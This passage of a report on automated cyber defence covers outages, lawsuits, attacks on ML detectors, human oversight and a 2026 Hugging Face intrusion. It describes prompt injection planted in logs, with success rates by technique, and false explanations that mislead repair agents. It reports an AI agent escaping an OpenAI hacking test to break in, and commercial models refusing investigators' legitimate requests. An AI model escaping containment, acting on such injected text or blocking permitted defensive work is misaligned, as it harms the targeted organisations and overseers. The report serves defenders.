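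Microsoft's monitoring detected the problem within two minutes. Engineers had relieved most of it by 13:58 by rerouting traffic, but some effects lasted until 19:43. One reason for the delay, according to a third-party copy of the timeline, *Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), was that a device in Europe kept attracting traffic after the control system had sent it a command to stop, and engineers had to remove it from the network.

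Microsoft first said that an error in its defences had amplified the attack, as reported in Help Net Security's *Microsoft* (2024). The later review supports the narrower criticism that the software could not completely undo its response, although it identified the attack correctly and its filters worked. Ending blocks and diversions needs as much testing as starting them. Microsoft added the missing configuration and planned better monitoring for cases where its protection system still carries traffic but no longer receives commands.

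Automatic responses can also remove capacity when a system has little to spare. Suppose ten servers share 1,000 requests a second, and each can handle 120. If a health check restarts two of them, the other eight receive 125 requests a second each. They become overloaded, fail the same check and restart in turn, until no server is available.

A similar failure occurred in Azure's Swedish region on 29 September 2026, though in a service that supports AI models rather than a security system. A software release emptied a temporary data store, and traffic to a shared service rose to about 20 times its normal level. Servers could no longer open connections to their database, so they failed an automatic health check and restarted, which left fewer to handle the load. Microsoft reports that the disruption lasted almost six hours. Adding servers and memory had little effect, and recovery began only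 after engineers changed the health check. A network defence program that isolates any computer showing signs of overload could cause the same kind of collapse.

### Why companies seldom publish wrong blocks

Among these cases, defective updates caused the most widespread outages. Wrong judgements could still do as much harm in total, but they get less attention. Millions of people can see a Cloudflare outage within minutes, so the company has to explain it, while a wrong block often goes unnoticed and the supplier is never asked about it.

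Small filtering errors can turn away more people over a year than a large outage. If a website has 100,000 visitors a day and its filter wrongly blocks 0.1% of them, it turns away 100 people a day, or 36,500 a year. A single three-hour outage would affect about 12,500, if visits were spread evenly through the day. The website would publicly apologise for the outage but probably wouldn't report the filter's errors.

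Suppliers have the records to estimate such errors, at least roughly, but rarely publish more than a summary. Microsoft reports the precision of its containment actions but not their number, and Cloudflare does not report the legitimate traffic it dropped. Published outages are therefore good evidence of how defence software breaks but not of how often it makes such errors.

The record also contains little evidence about software that chooses its own responses. None of the outages resulted from an autonomous program choosing a bad response, but this may be because few organisations let software make such choices on important networks.

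### Who pays for an outage?

ITPro reports an estimate that the CrowdStrike outage cost the affected companies $5.4 billion, or about $635 for each of the 8.5 million computers. The losses were very uneven. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *DOT drops investigation of Delta for CrowdStrike outage* (2026) reports that Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights in five days, affecting more than a million customers, while United Airlines cancelled about 1,500. Delta puts its loss at more than $500 million.

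Delta sued CrowdStrike, arguing that the company had released the update with minimal testing and without a staged release, and had installed it on Delta's computers without permission, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. CrowdStrike countersued in October 2024. Both CrowdStrike and Microsoft said Delta recovered slowly because its systems were outdated and it had refused their help.

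The same faulty file caused far fewer cancellations at United than at Delta, which gives the second argument some support. But the airlines may have had different numbers of affected computers, or lost different systems. Even if Delta's systems prolonged the disruption, they did not cause the crash.

In May 2025 a Georgia judge, Kelly Lee Ellerbe, let Delta try to prove that CrowdStrike was grossly negligent, meaning much more careless than in an ordinary mistake. News outlets interpreted the ruling differently. KSL's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* reported that Delta could pursue much of its case. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* emphasised that the judge had dismissed the claims of fraud, product liability and deceptive business practices, but had allowed one of computer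 trespass. Georgia courts can dismiss a claim at that stage only if they are certain it cannot succeed, so the ruling shows little about who is right.

Delta might win its lawsuit and still recover little. A lawyer named Kolochenko told Security Management that most security suppliers' contracts exclude or cap damages of this kind, though evidence at trial could change the outcome. Transportation Today's report also suggests that the contract may limit any award. If a contract capped damages at a yearly fee of $5 million, the supplier would bear at most 1% of a $500 million loss, and would have much less reason than the customer to delay an urgent update for testing.

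Both lawsuits were still pending in June 2026, when the Atlanta paper reported that the US Department of Transportation had closed its investigation into Delta. The department found that the airline had given passengers prompt refunds and adequate help.

Other attempts to assign the cost have had mixed results. A federal judge dismissed a suit by CrowdStrike's shareholders, who claimed the company had misled them about its testing. He found that they had not shown intent to defraud, which is separate from whether the testing was adequate. An insurer has told a court that it owes United nothing for the outage because other parties have already compensated the airline, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*.

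Passengers are in an even harder position because they have no contract with CrowdStrike. *Flyer Says Justices Must Hear CrowdStrike Tech-Outage Suit* (Curley, 2026) reports that one passenger asked the US Supreme Court in September 2026 to hear a proposed class action against the company. He wants the court to decide how far the Airline Deregulation Act, a federal law that prevents states from regulating airline prices and services, also blocks claims like his.

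## How can an attacker exploit software that defends by itself?

The CrowdStrike and Cloudflare outages were accidents, but an attacker who knows how defence software reacts can cause similar damage on purpose. An attacker's main options against an alarm that only informs people are to avoid setting it off or to set it off so often that people ignore it. If the software responds by itself, the attacker can also trigger its response against someone innocent or take over the permissions it uses to respond.

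### Making hostile traffic look normal

Evasion means changing malicious data until a detector classifies it as harmless, while keeping the attack effective. Detectors that cannot read encrypted traffic classify it by the size and timing of its packets, and an attacker can change both.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems*, built a program that automatically disguises hostile traffic to get past detectors. One part learned from public recordings what ordinary traffic looks like. Another, trained by reinforcement learning, chose a few packets in a hostile flow and gave them sizes and delays typical of ordinary traffic. The training rewarded it when the altered traffic passed the detector and penalised it for changing too much or weakening the attack. Across 80 test scenarios and six detectors, the program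 succeeded more than 96% of the time.

The program had no information about the detectors' design or training data. Its only feedback was whether each flow got through. An attacker can get the same feedback from an inline sensor, which drops connections, but not from a passive sensor that sends alerts to an analyst. Even if each variant of an attack has only a 10% chance of passing, independently of the others, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 variants will pass.

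Some researchers doubt that real attackers work this way. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites earlier work that found no concrete evidence of any intruder using gradients, which describe how a model's output responds to small changes in its input, and considers simple blind changes to traffic more practical. This is a good objection to experiments that give the attacker a copy of the detector, but it has less force against Liu and colleagues, whose method needs no access to the model. However, their attacker must first send probes, and a defender might notice repeated failed connections from an unfamiliar source.

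Engineers can train detectors on disguised attacks, or build detectors with a mathematical guarantee against small changes. The guarantee covers only changes up to a stated size, and Liu and colleagues evaded a detector that had one. An intruder's actions after arriving are harder to disguise, because someone who wants a file must eventually open it. But that evidence comes too late to stop the traffic that brought the intruder in, and collecting it requires software on every computer.

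### Corrupting what the system learns

Poisoning manipulates the data a system learns from. In the earlier example, a server usually received 40 requests a minute from one network, so 100 looked extremely unusual. Suppose the model recalculates its average every week, and an attacker raises the rate by five requests a minute each week. No single increase stands out, but after 12 weeks the model treats 100 requests a minute as normal.

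Nelson and colleagues showed in 2008 that an attacker who controlled only 1% of the messages used to train SpamBayes, an email filter, could make it useless. There is less evidence about current network defences. In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues mention two earlier studies in which attackers misled reinforcement-learning defenders by tampering with telemetry, but both assumed the attacker already had privileged access to the network.

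An attacker may not need that access if a system learns from reports that outsiders can send. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a coding assistant that learns from users' reports which software libraries work. An attacker reports failures for the safe libraries and successes for a malicious one, and the assistant starts to recommend the malicious one. Engineers can look for a single source that supplies, say, 90% of the failure reports for one tool, but that check misses an attacker who spreads the reports over thousands of hijacked devices.

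An attacker might also exploit the software through analysts' verdicts. Sophos's triage system learned to predict which alerts analysts would decline to investigate. An attacker who repeatedly triggered one kind of alert with harmless activity might teach analysts to dismiss those alerts, and the software would then learn to close them.

Engineers can limit poisoning by testing each retrained model on a fixed set of known attacks before they release it, but they learn little from this test about how the model handles other attacks. They also cannot simply stop retraining, because the model would become less accurate as the data changed. A patient attacker can make poisoned data look like the legitimate changes that retraining is meant to follow.

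### Flooding the queue

An attacker can hide an intrusion by flooding analysts with other alerts. If analysts have time to read only the 200 highest-ranked alerts each day, the attacker can trigger 200 that rank above the intrusion. This can work even if the software makes no mistake about the intrusion itself.

Many teams already receive more alerts than they can read. Analysts in a user study for *SherAgent* (2026) needed 10 to 20 minutes to investigate one high-severity alert. At that rate, ten analysts working 40 hours each could investigate 1,200 to 2,400 such alerts a week. An attacker who triggered 1,000 in one night would use up 42% to 83% of the team's working week.

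These figures describe ordinary workloads, not deliberate floods of alerts. But *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series* (2026) argues that the most serious failures come from sudden surges in alerts rather than the background rate, and an attacker can choose when a surge happens.

An attacker can also overload the software with a flood of traffic. The clearest experiment was on China's Great Firewall, a censorship system that, like an inline defence, inspects and blocks traffic automatically. In April 2024 it began blocking connections that use QUIC, an encrypted protocol, based on the website identified in the opening packet, which the firewall must decrypt to read. When researchers sent it large numbers of these opening packets, it let more forbidden connections through. Random packets sent at the same rate had no such effect, so the flood worked by using up processing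 time rather than bandwidth.

The usual defences against a flood of false alerts are to group related alerts, limit how many each source can add to the queue, and let software investigate more of them. Grouping can hide a real alert among similar false ones, and an attacker with many addresses can avoid a limit on each source. Software can investigate more alerts than people can, but the attacker may need fewer resources to generate an alert than the defender needs to investigate it.

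### Provoking the defence into harming its owner

An attacker can also make harmless things look hostile. If the software responds automatically, it then does the damage itself, possibly to its owner's customers, staff or suppliers.

An attacker can make security software delete the files it is meant to protect. Bar and Cohen (2023), in *EDR = Erase Data Remotely by Cooking Unforgettable (Byte) Signature Dish*, found a short piece of text that Microsoft Defender and a Kaspersky product, which both protect individual computers, flagged as malware. A stranger can often get text into an organisation's files without breaking in, because web servers log requests and websites store what visitors type into forms. When the text reached a log or a database, the security software deleted the whole file. The researchers found ten ways to cause this. Slides from their 2024 talk at the Black Hat security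 conference report that they remotely deleted four different databases.

Microsoft fixed some routes, including remote database deletion, but rated the rest as moderate and left them open. Kaspersky planned improvements but had released no patch by August 2023. Machine-learning products from three companies were not vulnerable to this method, so the simpler automated systems were easier to exploit in this case. Bar and Cohen work for SafeBreach, which sells security testing, but Microsoft's fix confirms their central finding.

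Forged addresses can provoke a block in a similar way. A packet's sender writes the return address, and some networks do not check that it is genuine. In October 2024 someone sent out scans that appeared to come from Tor, a network of volunteers' computers that hides its users' locations. *Defending the Tor network* (gus, 2024), a post on the Tor Project's blog, reports that the scans set off automated abuse complaints to the companies hosting those computers, and that some of the companies took a few of the computers offline. Tor's users noticed no effect, and investigators identified and stopped the source on 7 November.

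The Great Firewall had the same weakness on a larger scale. After it sees a forbidden QUIC request, it blocks traffic between the two computers for about three minutes, so an attacker can cut their connection by forging such a request. Zohaib, Zao and colleagues tested this on their own machines, between a server in China and 32 locations elsewhere. The forged requests heavily disrupted the connection from 17 locations, partly disrupted it from seven, and had no effect on eight. *Exposing and Circumventing SNI-based QUIC Censorship of the Great Firewall of China* reports that the firewall stopped blocking QUIC in both directions after the researchers disclosed the problem in 2025, but that the attack remained possible from inside China.

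A short expiry time protects against accidental blocks much better than against provoked ones, because an attacker can forge another request as soon as the block ends. A stronger defence is to block a sender only after it has answered a message, because someone who forges an address does not normally receive the reply and so cannot answer. But the sensor must then track every connection and let the first packets through. The check also fails if the attacker controls a real computer. A hijacked laptop in a supplier's office, for example, can send hostile traffic from an address that the whole office shares.

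The software can also respond more narrowly, by dropping suspicious packets without blocking the whole address. Liu and colleagues note that open-source inline detectors do this by default. This makes it harder for an attacker to provoke the software into cutting off innocent people, but it can make evasion easier because the attacker can keep testing disguises from the same address.

### Planting instructions in logs

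A language model receives both its instructions and its evidence as text, and attackers write some of that evidence. A log may record the page an intruder requested, the username they tried, and the browser name they sent. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) therefore treats logs as untrusted input. It adds that decoys increase the risk, because an intruder can leave text in a decoy and expect a defender to read it.

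Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, measured how well this works. For each test, they generated 200 artificial log entries and planted text in the 120 that were malicious. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini then classified each entry, summarised it or recommended a response. The planted text succeeded if the model treated the malicious entry as harmless, left out or played down the attack, or advised against acting. Each cell of this table gives the success rate without a defence, then the rate when the researchers marked log fields as untrusted and restricted the model to a fixed set of answers.

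| Planted text | Classifying | Summarising | Recommending a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false claim of authority | 68%, 33% | 49%, 24% | 34%, 20% |
| A fake end to the log, followed by a harmless verdict | 17%, 16% | 96%, 38% | 39%, 10% |
| An order to ignore earlier instructions | 0%, 0% | 7%, 0% | 9%, 1% |
| An order disguised as encoded data | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |

Across all the tests, the defence cut the attacks' average success rate from 26.6% to 11.8%. Restricting the model to fixed answers did not always help. In classification, marking the fields as untrusted cut the success rate of false-authority attacks from 68% to 15%, but the rate was 33% when the researchers also restricted the answers. The planted text may already have changed how the model reads the evidence before it chooses from a fixed list.

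Summaries were the easiest to corrupt. Without a defence, the researchers' check found no explicit "benign" labels in the summaries produced with the fake ending, but 96% of those summaries omitted the attack, played it down or concluded that no action was necessary, so a program that searched only for wrong labels would have missed them.

GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, the logs were artificial, and the model could not act on its conclusions. Newer models may resist better. Pandey and Bhujang built a simulator from earlier research, and it predicted that direct orders would succeed 92% of the time in classification without a defence. The real model followed none of them, so findings about planted instructions can go out of date quickly.

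#### False explanations instead of orders

Pasquini and colleagues tested agents that repair faults in computer systems by reading telemetry, diagnosing the problem, and running commands or proposing a fix. The researchers triggered errors that left misleading text in the telemetry. The text included a false explanation and a "solution" that would weaken the system, such as going back to a version with known security flaws, but it did not order the agent to do anything.

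The agents adopted the harmful solution in about 90% of 180 trials (96% with GPT-4o and 84% with GPT-4.1). Another model judged the results, and the researchers found no errors in the 20 they checked by hand. By contrast, ten standard planted orders all failed in the setting where the main attack had worked best, and the agents identified the text as malicious in just over half of those trials. Filters for detecting planted orders also missed the false explanations.

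The agents sometimes made the false explanation more convincing. In one trial, the agent looked up the exact version of the web server, which the attacker had not supplied, and added it to its report. A person reviewing the report would have seen a correct detail supporting a false diagnosis.

Pasquini and colleagues also built the most successful defence in these studies. Before deployment, it sends a unique marker through every public entry point and records where the marker appears in the telemetry. Whenever the agent reads those fields, the defence replaces their contents with a neutral label such as "User 12". The same user always gets the same label, so the agent can still follow one user through the logs. None of the original attacks succeeded against it.

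The defence fails if the engineers overlook an entry point, if the telemetry has no regular structure, or if the attacker reaches the agent another way, for example through a malicious tool. It might also work less well for security than for repairs, because technicians seldom need to know what a visitor typed but security analysts often do. Text such as "../../" in a request is the evidence of the attack. The researchers expect their attack to work on AI tools in security operations centres, but did not test this.

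Other designers accept that an attacker may deceive the model, so they restrict what it can do. In *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026), one program screens all text going to and from the model, and another accepts only commands from an approved list. PocketAgents, which puts a fixed check between the model and the network, works similarly. Barbieri and colleagues, who designed it, acknowledge that a crafted log line could still lead the model to a wrong conclusion. An approved list prevents the model from installing a malicious program, but an attacker might still get the model to block the wrong computer or do nothing.

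### The defender's permissions as a target

Defence software needs extensive permissions to be useful. It may be allowed to read every file, stop any program, isolate computers and suspend accounts. A criminal who takes over the console that manages protection for a company's 10,000 computers could isolate all of them.

SafeBreach demonstrated part of this danger with Defender-Pretender, a tool that took control of Windows Defender. It let malicious programs run undetected and made Defender delete an administrator's data. The researchers also used it to delete operating system files and drivers.

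That was a demonstration, but real attackers routinely try to switch defences off. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, lists many examples under *Impair Defenses*. The group Indrik Spider stopped Windows Defender from scanning downloaded files, Kimsuky turned off Windows Security Center, and malware from the Lazarus Group tried to shut down McAfee's programs. These examples are good evidence that attackers interfere with defence software, but not that they commonly turn it against its owner.

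An attacker can also influence an autonomous defender without taking it over. Zhang and colleagues designed their defence for an intruder who can delay, drop, replay or invent telemetry from parts of the network. The software may then make sensible choices based on false information. Its own response can make that information worse, as on the Swedish range, where a command to block a machine also cut off that machine's alerts. An intruder who knew of such a fault could trigger the block and then work unobserved on that machine.

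Engineers can give the software fewer permissions, but a program that cannot isolate a server also cannot isolate one that an attacker controls.

### Are people harder to deceive?

Supporters of automation reply that attackers deceive people too. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* reports that overloaded analysts suppress whole categories of alerts, skim by severity and rely too heavily on their tools' scores. Skilled attackers can exploit all three habits. According to the blog post on the Tor case, people who refused to investigate made the effects of the false complaints worse. Pasquini and colleagues wrote their false explanations to look plausible to human reviewers as well as to software.

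No published experiment seems to have given the same manipulated alerts to both analysts and software. The closest comparison is the test on the Swedish range, where people caused far less disruption than the agents when both faced false alerts. But only five people took part, and the false alerts came from ordinary activity, not from an attacker. The user study for SherAgent measured how long analysts took, not how easily an attacker could deceive them.

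People and software probably differ more in how their errors spread than in whether they make them. A trick that fools one analyst in ten would succeed at about five of 50 companies that each have one analyst. If the companies instead ran identical software, it would succeed at all of them or none. An attacker can also test the trick on a private copy of the software, but not on a particular analyst.

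Software also acts on an error immediately, whereas a person who has to delete a company's database by hand has time to wonder why. A person who approves hundreds of recommendations an hour has less time to do so. However, a supplier who discovers a successful trick can correct every copy of the software within hours, while training thousands of analysts to recognise it takes much longer.

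## Can people supervise decisions made at machine speed?

An attacker can keep working while a person reviews the software's decision. Human approval is therefore worthwhile only if the mistakes it prevents would have done more harm than the attacker does during the delay.

### Why approval of every step can be too slow

Some attacks, such as the 35-second flood that Cloudflare stopped, end before anyone could approve a response. Intrusions usually take longer, and security teams have built their procedures around having that time. Rapid7, a security company, warns that many of these procedures still rely on there being time between the stages of an attack.

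The time available for human supervision may be short. Clark's *AI agent at the wheel* describes an intrusion that the security company Sysdig observed, in which a language-model agent moved through several systems and copied an internal database within an hour. If an analyst needs five minutes to notice an alert and ten to investigate it, each approval takes a quarter of that hour. However, Rapid7 and Sysdig both sell security products, and one fast intrusion doesn't show how long a typical one takes.

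Sometimes nobody acts on the alert. In 2013 criminals stole 40 million card numbers from the American retailer Target. Bloomberg Businessweek reported in *Missed Alarms and 40 Million Stolen Credit Card Numbers* (2014) that Target's security software had detected the criminals' malicious programs and could have deleted them automatically. According to two people who audited the system, the security team had turned that function off. The team did not respond to the alerts in time.

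### How many analysts would it take?

Even when minutes don't matter, a team may have too many alerts to review. The detector in the earlier example raised about 1,010 alerts a day, ten of them real. Reviewing them all at 10 minutes each would take about 168 hours, a day's work for 21 analysts on eight-hour shifts. To cover weekends too, the team would need about 30 people, each working five shifts a week.

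| Minutes per alert | Hours of work per day | Analysts per day | People employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 84 | 10.5 | 15 |
| 10 | 168 | 21 | 30 |
| 20 | 337 | 42 | 59 |

These figures leave no room for holidays, illness or a busy hour. With 21 analysts a day, seven are on duty at a time. Together they can investigate 42 alerts an hour, about as many as arrive on average, so they could never clear a backlog. Each analyst would investigate 48 alerts a day and see a real one roughly every other day.

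Security Boulevard's *Threat Actors Don't Punch in 9 to 5* (2025) covers an industry report in which most alerts arrived after hours or at weekends. A security executive quoted in the article says this is partly because attackers deliberately strike when staff are away. Companies with offices around the world can avoid night shifts on weekdays by having each region cover its own daytime. GitLab's *Security Operations On-Call Guide* describes such a rota, with engineers scheduled separately for weekends.

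Software that closed 90% of the false alerts, like the model in Canale's study, would leave about 106 alerts a day, enough work for slightly more than two analysts. But it would also close three to five of the ten real alerts, so the analysts would not see them.

### What software doesn't know about the organisation

The best argument for human approval is that telemetry often lacks the information that would show an alert to be harmless. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 people who worked in security operations centres and interviewed 21. Participants confirmed that their tools raised large numbers of false alarms. Many of these were what the researchers call benign triggers, meaning that the tool correctly detected the behaviour it was looking for, but the organisation had a legitimate reason for it. (The study was qualitative, so the 99% in its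 title is not a measured rate.)

An administrator who resets 500 passwords after a company merger behaves much like an intruder who is taking over accounts. A better detector would still register 500 resets, but an analyst can phone the administrator and ask about them.

Software seldom has the information to judge how much harm a wrong block would do, for example when a monthly transfer to a bank contains the payroll.

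Supporters of automation reply that organisations can write much of this down. They can give the software a list of critical machines and a calendar of planned changes, and Microsoft's automatic isolation already treats workstations differently from the servers that check logins. But these records go out of date, and staff may not record an urgent change until after they have made it.

Human approval adds context only if the approver knows the business or can quickly reach someone who does. An analyst working for an outside contractor at 3 a.m. may have as little information about the payroll as the software has.

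On the Swedish cyber range, people caused much less disruption than the software agents, even though the organisation was imaginary and they had no prior knowledge of it. Their advantage probably came from recognising false alerts.

### When is approval worth the delay?

Extending the earlier blocking formula shows when software should wait for a person. As before, *p* is the probability the traffic is hostile and *C* is the cost of a wrong block. Let *D* be the damage an attack does while the software waits, and *k* the share of wrong blocks the person catches.

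If the software blocks at once, wrong blocks cost (1 − *p*) × *C* on average. Approval avoids a share *k* of that cost but adds *p* × *D*, because correct blocks also have to wait. Approval is therefore worth the delay when

(1 − *p*) × *k* × *C* > *p* × *D*

This assumes that the software would otherwise block, and that the person never rejects a correct block.

Suppose the software estimates a 95% chance that an attack is real, and a person who must approve each block catches 80% of the software's mistakes. If a wrong block would halt a factory at a cost of $1,000,000, approval avoids an average loss of $40,000, so it is worthwhile if the delay adds less than about $42,000 to the cost of a real attack. If a wrong block would only keep a $500 customer off a website, approval avoids an average loss of $20 and is worthwhile only if the delay adds less than about $21.

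The result depends heavily on *k*. If the person catches only 20% of the mistakes, approval in the factory example is worthwhile only when the delay adds less than about $10,500. Few organisations know their own *k*, but experiments on people who work with automated advice give some idea of it.

### Deference to automated advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice instead of checking other evidence. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) studied it in students doing a simulated flight task, some of whom had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid missed an event, these students responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though other instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it. This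 corresponds to a *k* of about 35% in the formula.

Experts are also susceptible to automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms alongside suggestions that the radiologists believed came from AI, some of which the researchers had made wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
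|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 45% |

Experience made almost no difference to the radiologists' accuracy when the software's suggestion was right, but more than doubled it when the suggestion was wrong. Even the most experienced group got most of those cases wrong. A hospital that checked only cases where the software was right would not discover which of its radiologists could catch the software's errors.

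Security analysts may do better or worse than this. They can search logs for further evidence, which a radiologist with one set of images cannot do, but they have much less time per decision when alerts arrive in the hundreds.

### Alarm fatigue

Alarm fatigue means responding more slowly, or not at all, after too many false alarms. Axelsson could only infer its effect on security staff, but Layman and Roden (2023) tested the effect of false alarms directly in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate on Analyst Performance*. Participants judged whether simulated intrusion alerts were real, with 50% of the alerts false for one group and 86% false for the other.

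The group with more false alerts took 40% longer, and its precision was 47% lower (both figures compare medians). Its recall was not significantly different. The fall in precision could be due to the lower proportion of real alerts rather than fatigue. If participants in both groups recognised 80% of real alerts and wrongly accepted 20% of false ones, precision would be 80% in the group with fewer false alerts and 39% in the other, a drop of about half, even if both worked equally carefully. The difference in the proportion of real alerts cannot explain the extra time.

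People are also worse at detecting rare events. In *Hacking the Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) had people process simulated email, some of it malicious. Participants detected a smaller share of the attacks when 1% of messages were malicious than when 5% or 20% were. They were not security analysts, but the result is discouraging for anyone who supervises reliable software. If the software is right 999 times in 1,000, its errors are ten times rarer than the rarest attacks in that experiment.

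### Loss of skill

Bainbridge (1983) pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* that designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the operator with the rest. The operator must then take over in the most difficult situations, with less practice than before.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) may have measured this loss of skill in doctors, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Four Polish centres had introduced AI that points out adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In colonoscopies carried out without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could account for some of the fall.

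No comparable measurement of security analysts seems to exist. The risk is plausible, because new analysts often learn by investigating routine alerts, which software closes first. An organisation that cut its team from 21 analysts to two would also have fewer people to call on if the software failed.

### Analysts who work with AI

Recent studies of security analysts have mostly found that AI helps them. *Beyond the Hype*, a 2025 report from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, describes an experiment with 148 participants. Those who had AI assistance finished investigations 45% to 61% faster and were 22% to 29% more accurate. Dropzone AI, which makes the assistant they used, commissioned the study.

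Averages like these can hide a low *k*. Suppose analysts are right 80% of the time without help, and the software is right 95% of the time. With the software, analysts are right in 97% of the cases where it is right and 30% of those where it is wrong. Their overall accuracy rises to about 94%, but they accept 70% of the software's mistakes. An attacker who knows how to cause those mistakes would benefit from the analysts' use of the software.

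Analysts may also limit their own reliance on AI. Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs in the SOC*, examined 3,090 questions that 45 analysts asked a language model over ten months. The analysts mostly asked it to explain commands or improve their writing, and generally made the important decisions themselves. However, they could consult this tool when they wished, and they may treat a queue of verdicts awaiting approval differently.

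Software can also check for what people have missed. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (Freitas and Gharib, 2026) describes an agent that continuously investigates incidents in Microsoft's Defender products, looks for gaps in the account of each attack, and raises an alert with an explanation when it finds one. This adds to the analysts' work, but the agent doesn't need them to have time to look for the gaps themselves.

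### The Hugging Face intrusion, from the defenders' side

The intruder that broke into the AI hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026 was an AI agent that had escaped from an OpenAI test of its hacking ability. Hugging Face did not yet know this when it disclosed the intrusion on 16 July.

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes the company's reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* (skybrian) quotes the company's estimate that the agent spent roughly two and a half days inside the company's systems.

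#### Detection

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company used a language model to triage its security telemetry and separate real signals from the daily noise. Recognising that several of these signals belonged to the same attack revealed the intrusion.

Correlating events mattered because each one revealed little on its own. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the agent's actions failed. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes the company's explanation that defenders had to connect "thousands of low-signal events across several systems" while the agent kept trying new routes.

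It is less clear how quickly the alarm reached a person. Hugging Face published a detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July, and two companies that summarised it disagree about why the alarm was delayed. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* says that several tools produced signals but nothing combined them during the attack. SecureLayer7, which sells security testing, writes that the software did combine them but did not raise the alert's severity or page the team on call. Both say that the severity stayed too low.

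The company's disclosure fits SecureLayer7's account better. It credits correlation with exposing the intrusion, and its list of repairs includes a change so that a severe signal "pages a responder in minutes, any day of the week". It does not say outright that an early alert went unanswered, but the company would have had little need for that change if its alerts had already been reaching someone promptly.

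By noze's daily counts, two-thirds of the agent's actions took place over a weekend, with 7,677 on Saturday 11 July and 3,892 on Sunday 12 July. The last recorded action came on Monday afternoon, after the security team had cut off network access.

If SecureLayer7 is right, the software did the difficult part, and the failure was in a simple setting that decided whether to page someone. OpenNMS (2026), whose company makes network monitoring software, makes the similar general point that an alarm is useless on a screen nobody watches. A faster model would not have helped, but paging someone on Saturday morning might have, because the intrusion continued for two more days.

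#### Response and reconstruction

The agent acted too fast for people to have approved responses one action at a time. It averaged one action every 22 seconds over the whole period and one every 11 seconds on the Saturday. At ten minutes each, 17,600 actions would take one analyst about 2,900 hours to examine.

Stopping the agent required far fewer decisions. The company cut off the agent's access, closed the flaws it had used, rebuilt the affected machines, and replaced the stolen credentials. The company also brought in outside specialists and reported the incident to law enforcement. People could make these decisions in time to limit the damage, provided they knew about the intrusion.

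To find out what the agent had done, staff then ran language-model agents over a log of more than 17,000 events to rebuild the sequence, list the credentials the original agent had reached, and separate real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of days. That is plausible, since one person reading one event a minute would have needed more than 280 hours to get through the log.

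The search had to be thorough as well as fast. According to noze, a simple scan of the logs found only about a quarter as many exposed secrets as a second search, which the investigators ran after working out how the agent encoded its traffic. If they had stopped after the first scan, an intruder could still have had working passwords.

#### Models that refused to help

The company first sent the attack data to leading commercial models through their developers' services. The services blocked the requests because their safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out, and this delayed the investigation. noze names the models as Claude Opus and Fable, both made by Anthropic. Campbell and colleagues had measured the same problem in a student competition.

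The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which means its developer publishes the parameters so that others can run it on their own computers. Running the model themselves also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need one, but says it isn't arguing against safeguards on commercial models.

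SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that teams shouldn't assume their investigation tools will work on real attack material. A team could test this in advance by running its tools on the records of an old incident. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic offer their most capable cybersecurity models through restricted programmes. Approved defenders might meet fewer refusals, but an organisation that applies during an attack has to wait for approval.

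Nearly everything known about the defence comes from Hugging Face, which had reason to present its own tools favourably. Its account is still useful because it includes two failures, the refusals and the weak paging, that the company could have left out.

### What a supervisor can do

People cannot approve each of thousands of rapid actions, but they can decide in advance what the software may do, handle the cases it passes to them, and examine its decisions afterwards.

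Supervisors can set policy before an attack, so it takes no time during one. Each decision covers all later actions of the same kind. A supervisor can let the software block website visitors by itself but require approval before it stops a factory, as the formula recommends in those cases. Policy also includes apparently minor settings, such as how severe an alert must be to wake someone on a Saturday. The supervisor needs to consult the people who run the factory or the payroll, since they know what damage a wrong block would do.

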